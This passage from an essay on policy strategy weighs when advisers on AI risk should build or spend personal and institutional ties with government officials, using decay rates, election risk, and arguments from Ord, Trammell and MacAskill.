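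The formula also leaves out maintenance. If an opportunity to use a personal tie has a 20% chance of arising each year, the tie will on average have 32% of its original value left when one comes. Regular contact, if it could keep the tie at full value, would raise that to 100%. The average wait is five years, so upkeep would be worth up to about 14% of the tie's original value each year. But contact can't keep an official in his job, so part of that effort has to go into meeting his likely successors.

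A constant retention rate also misses the effect of elections, which can remove most of a relationship's value in one day. If an adviser knows only one party, and a crisis will come after an election that each party is equally likely to win, she can expect on average half the value the table shows. Dividing her effort equally between the parties gives the same average but ensures she has someone to call whichever party wins.

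That assumes half a relationship is worth half as much, but credibility may not work that way. In the odds example, eight correct answers to one official would earn his trust. If she instead gave four to each of two officials from different parties, she would have access to both parties, but both officials would still want to check her word. She can partly avoid this by giving both the same answer, for instance by testifying to a committee with members from both parties, so that one correct forecast adds to her credibility with everyone who heard it.

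The formula also assumes that the crisis doesn't affect the ties. Cairncross's dismissal shows how wrong that can be. A president who is angry about an emergency may remove the officials in charge of dealing with it, so an adviser is most likely to lose her best contact in the week she needs him.

Finally, the formula assumes she uses the tie only once. But good advice in one crisis may strengthen the tie for the next, which is a reason to use it early.

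### Ord on early and late work

In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord asked when a year of someone's work does the most good if a danger that could destroy humanity's future is decades away. He concluded that it depends on the kind of work.

One reason to work late is that people are nearsighted about distant risks, as Ord puts it, and may spend years on a version of the problem that never arises. But it is easier to change a field's direction before it has gathered momentum, and people who improve their skills or recruit colleagues early can get more done in every later year. Some work also has serial depth, meaning its steps have to happen one after another, so adding people at the end doesn't speed it up much. Ord concluded that the next decade should lean towards setting direction, self-improvement and growth, with more direct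 research on specific risks in the decades after that.

Ord was writing about labour in general, and ties to officials don't fit his scheme neatly. Building credibility has a lot of serial depth. An institute that hires eight advisers can't make an official trust any of them in three months if he has only one question a quarter whose answer he can check. This favours starting early. But nearsightedness is also severe, because an adviser has to guess both who will be in office and what the danger will be, and the example of Clayton suggests she'll often guess wrong.

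The growth argument is also weaker for relationships with officials. A researcher recruited in 2014 could recruit others by 2020, but an official befriended in 2014 had probably left the post by then. Ord's reasons for starting early therefore apply best to a trained group of experts and a respected institution, which can last, and much less to friendships with particular officials.

The same reasoning suggests when to deal with both parties. Nobody knows decades ahead which party will govern, so it makes sense to build a reputation that neither has a reason to reject. Once a crisis looks close, the people in office matter much more. Ord's decade of preparation ended in 2024, so by his schedule the balance should already be shifting from building capacity to using it.

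### The patient view

The economist Philip Trammell makes the best-known case for waiting in *Discounting for Patient Philanthropists* (2020). He considers a donor who cares as much about people in the future as about people today. Most other people are impatient, and interest rates partly reflect what they will pay to have money sooner. The donor can earn that premium by investing, then do more good later. Meanwhile, others who want results now are funding many of today's best opportunities. Trammell lowers the effective return to account for the risk that governments will seize the money or that its later managers will have different values.

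Trammell's argument for saving depends on the asset growing. At a real return of 5%, £100 becomes £163 after ten years. Over the same period, an unmaintained personal tie that was worth £100 would fall to £3, and an institution's reputation would fall to £35. If an adviser applied Trammell's advice directly to her contacts and saved them for a more important decade, she would have almost none left by then.

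A patient donor could instead keep the money and pay to build relationships with policymakers later. That works only if money can build them quickly. The Vaccine Taskforce suggests it sometimes can, since within weeks the government hired people with decades of industry contacts. But those contacts helped the government reach companies. A donor trying to reach ministers in the middle of a crisis has to compete with lobbyists who want the same access.

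One clear advantage of waiting is that a donor doesn't have to choose a political side before an election. The donor could wait for the result and then fund experts whom the winners are likely to trust. However, critics of Open Philanthropy's network used its funding as evidence against the experts it paid, so a donor's earlier grants and political gifts can limit whom the money can help.

Uncertainty about when a crisis will come is also not enough reason to delay building a relationship with a policymaker. If the chance of a crisis is the same every year and the relationship is worth building at all, it is worth building now, because the adviser will face the same choice next year unless the crisis has already come. Waiting makes sense if the danger is rising, or if the adviser will soon learn something important, such as who has won an election.

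### The view that a window is open now

The philosopher William MacAskill has given arguments both for saving resources and for using them early. In a 2019 essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he argued that any particular period is very unlikely to be the most influential one, which favours passing resources on to later generations. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. They thought people couldn't leave all the resulting problems for better AI to solve later, because some chances to act would already have passed.

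On the urgent view, if a tie to someone in government will lose most of its value before the next crisis, it is worth saving only if that crisis matters much more than the present opportunity. The table shows how much more. With a 20% yearly chance of a crisis, an adviser with a personal tie expects to have 32% of its value left when one comes, so she should hold back only if the later decision is more than about three times as important as the present one. For an institution, the threshold is about 1.6 times. If the adviser knows only the governing party, and it has an even chance of losing power before the crisis, her threshold rises to more than six times.

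These figures apply if asking for something now uses up the whole relationship. If she expects good advice to strengthen it, she has even less reason to hold back. She has more reason to hold back if a reckless request would ruin her reputation with everyone, including officials she hasn't met yet.

The urgent view is easy to overuse because somebody can always describe the present as a rare chance. In 2023 Suresh Venkatasubramanian expected Congress to lose interest in AI quickly, but three years later there was a presidential task force on AI. Much of what advisers achieved in the first rush also didn't last. Advisers who helped with Biden's order used their influence on a document that the next president cancelled with a signature, on the same day that most of their contacts left office. But the British advisers helped create an institute that is still testing models under a different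 government.

What an adviser asks for matters as well as when. A personal tie that loses 30% of its value a year is best used to obtain something that lasts longer, such as a law, an institute with its own budget, or a job for a younger expert whom both parties respect. In the United States a law usually needs votes from both parties, so an adviser with ties to only one has a reason to find a partner with ties to the other.

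The task force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027. Someone Clayton already trusts has good reason to call him before then. An expert who has never met him can't build a two-year record in the time left. That expert would probably do better to send a short, usable proposal through someone Clayton knows, or to offer it to the scientific advisers writing the report on risks.
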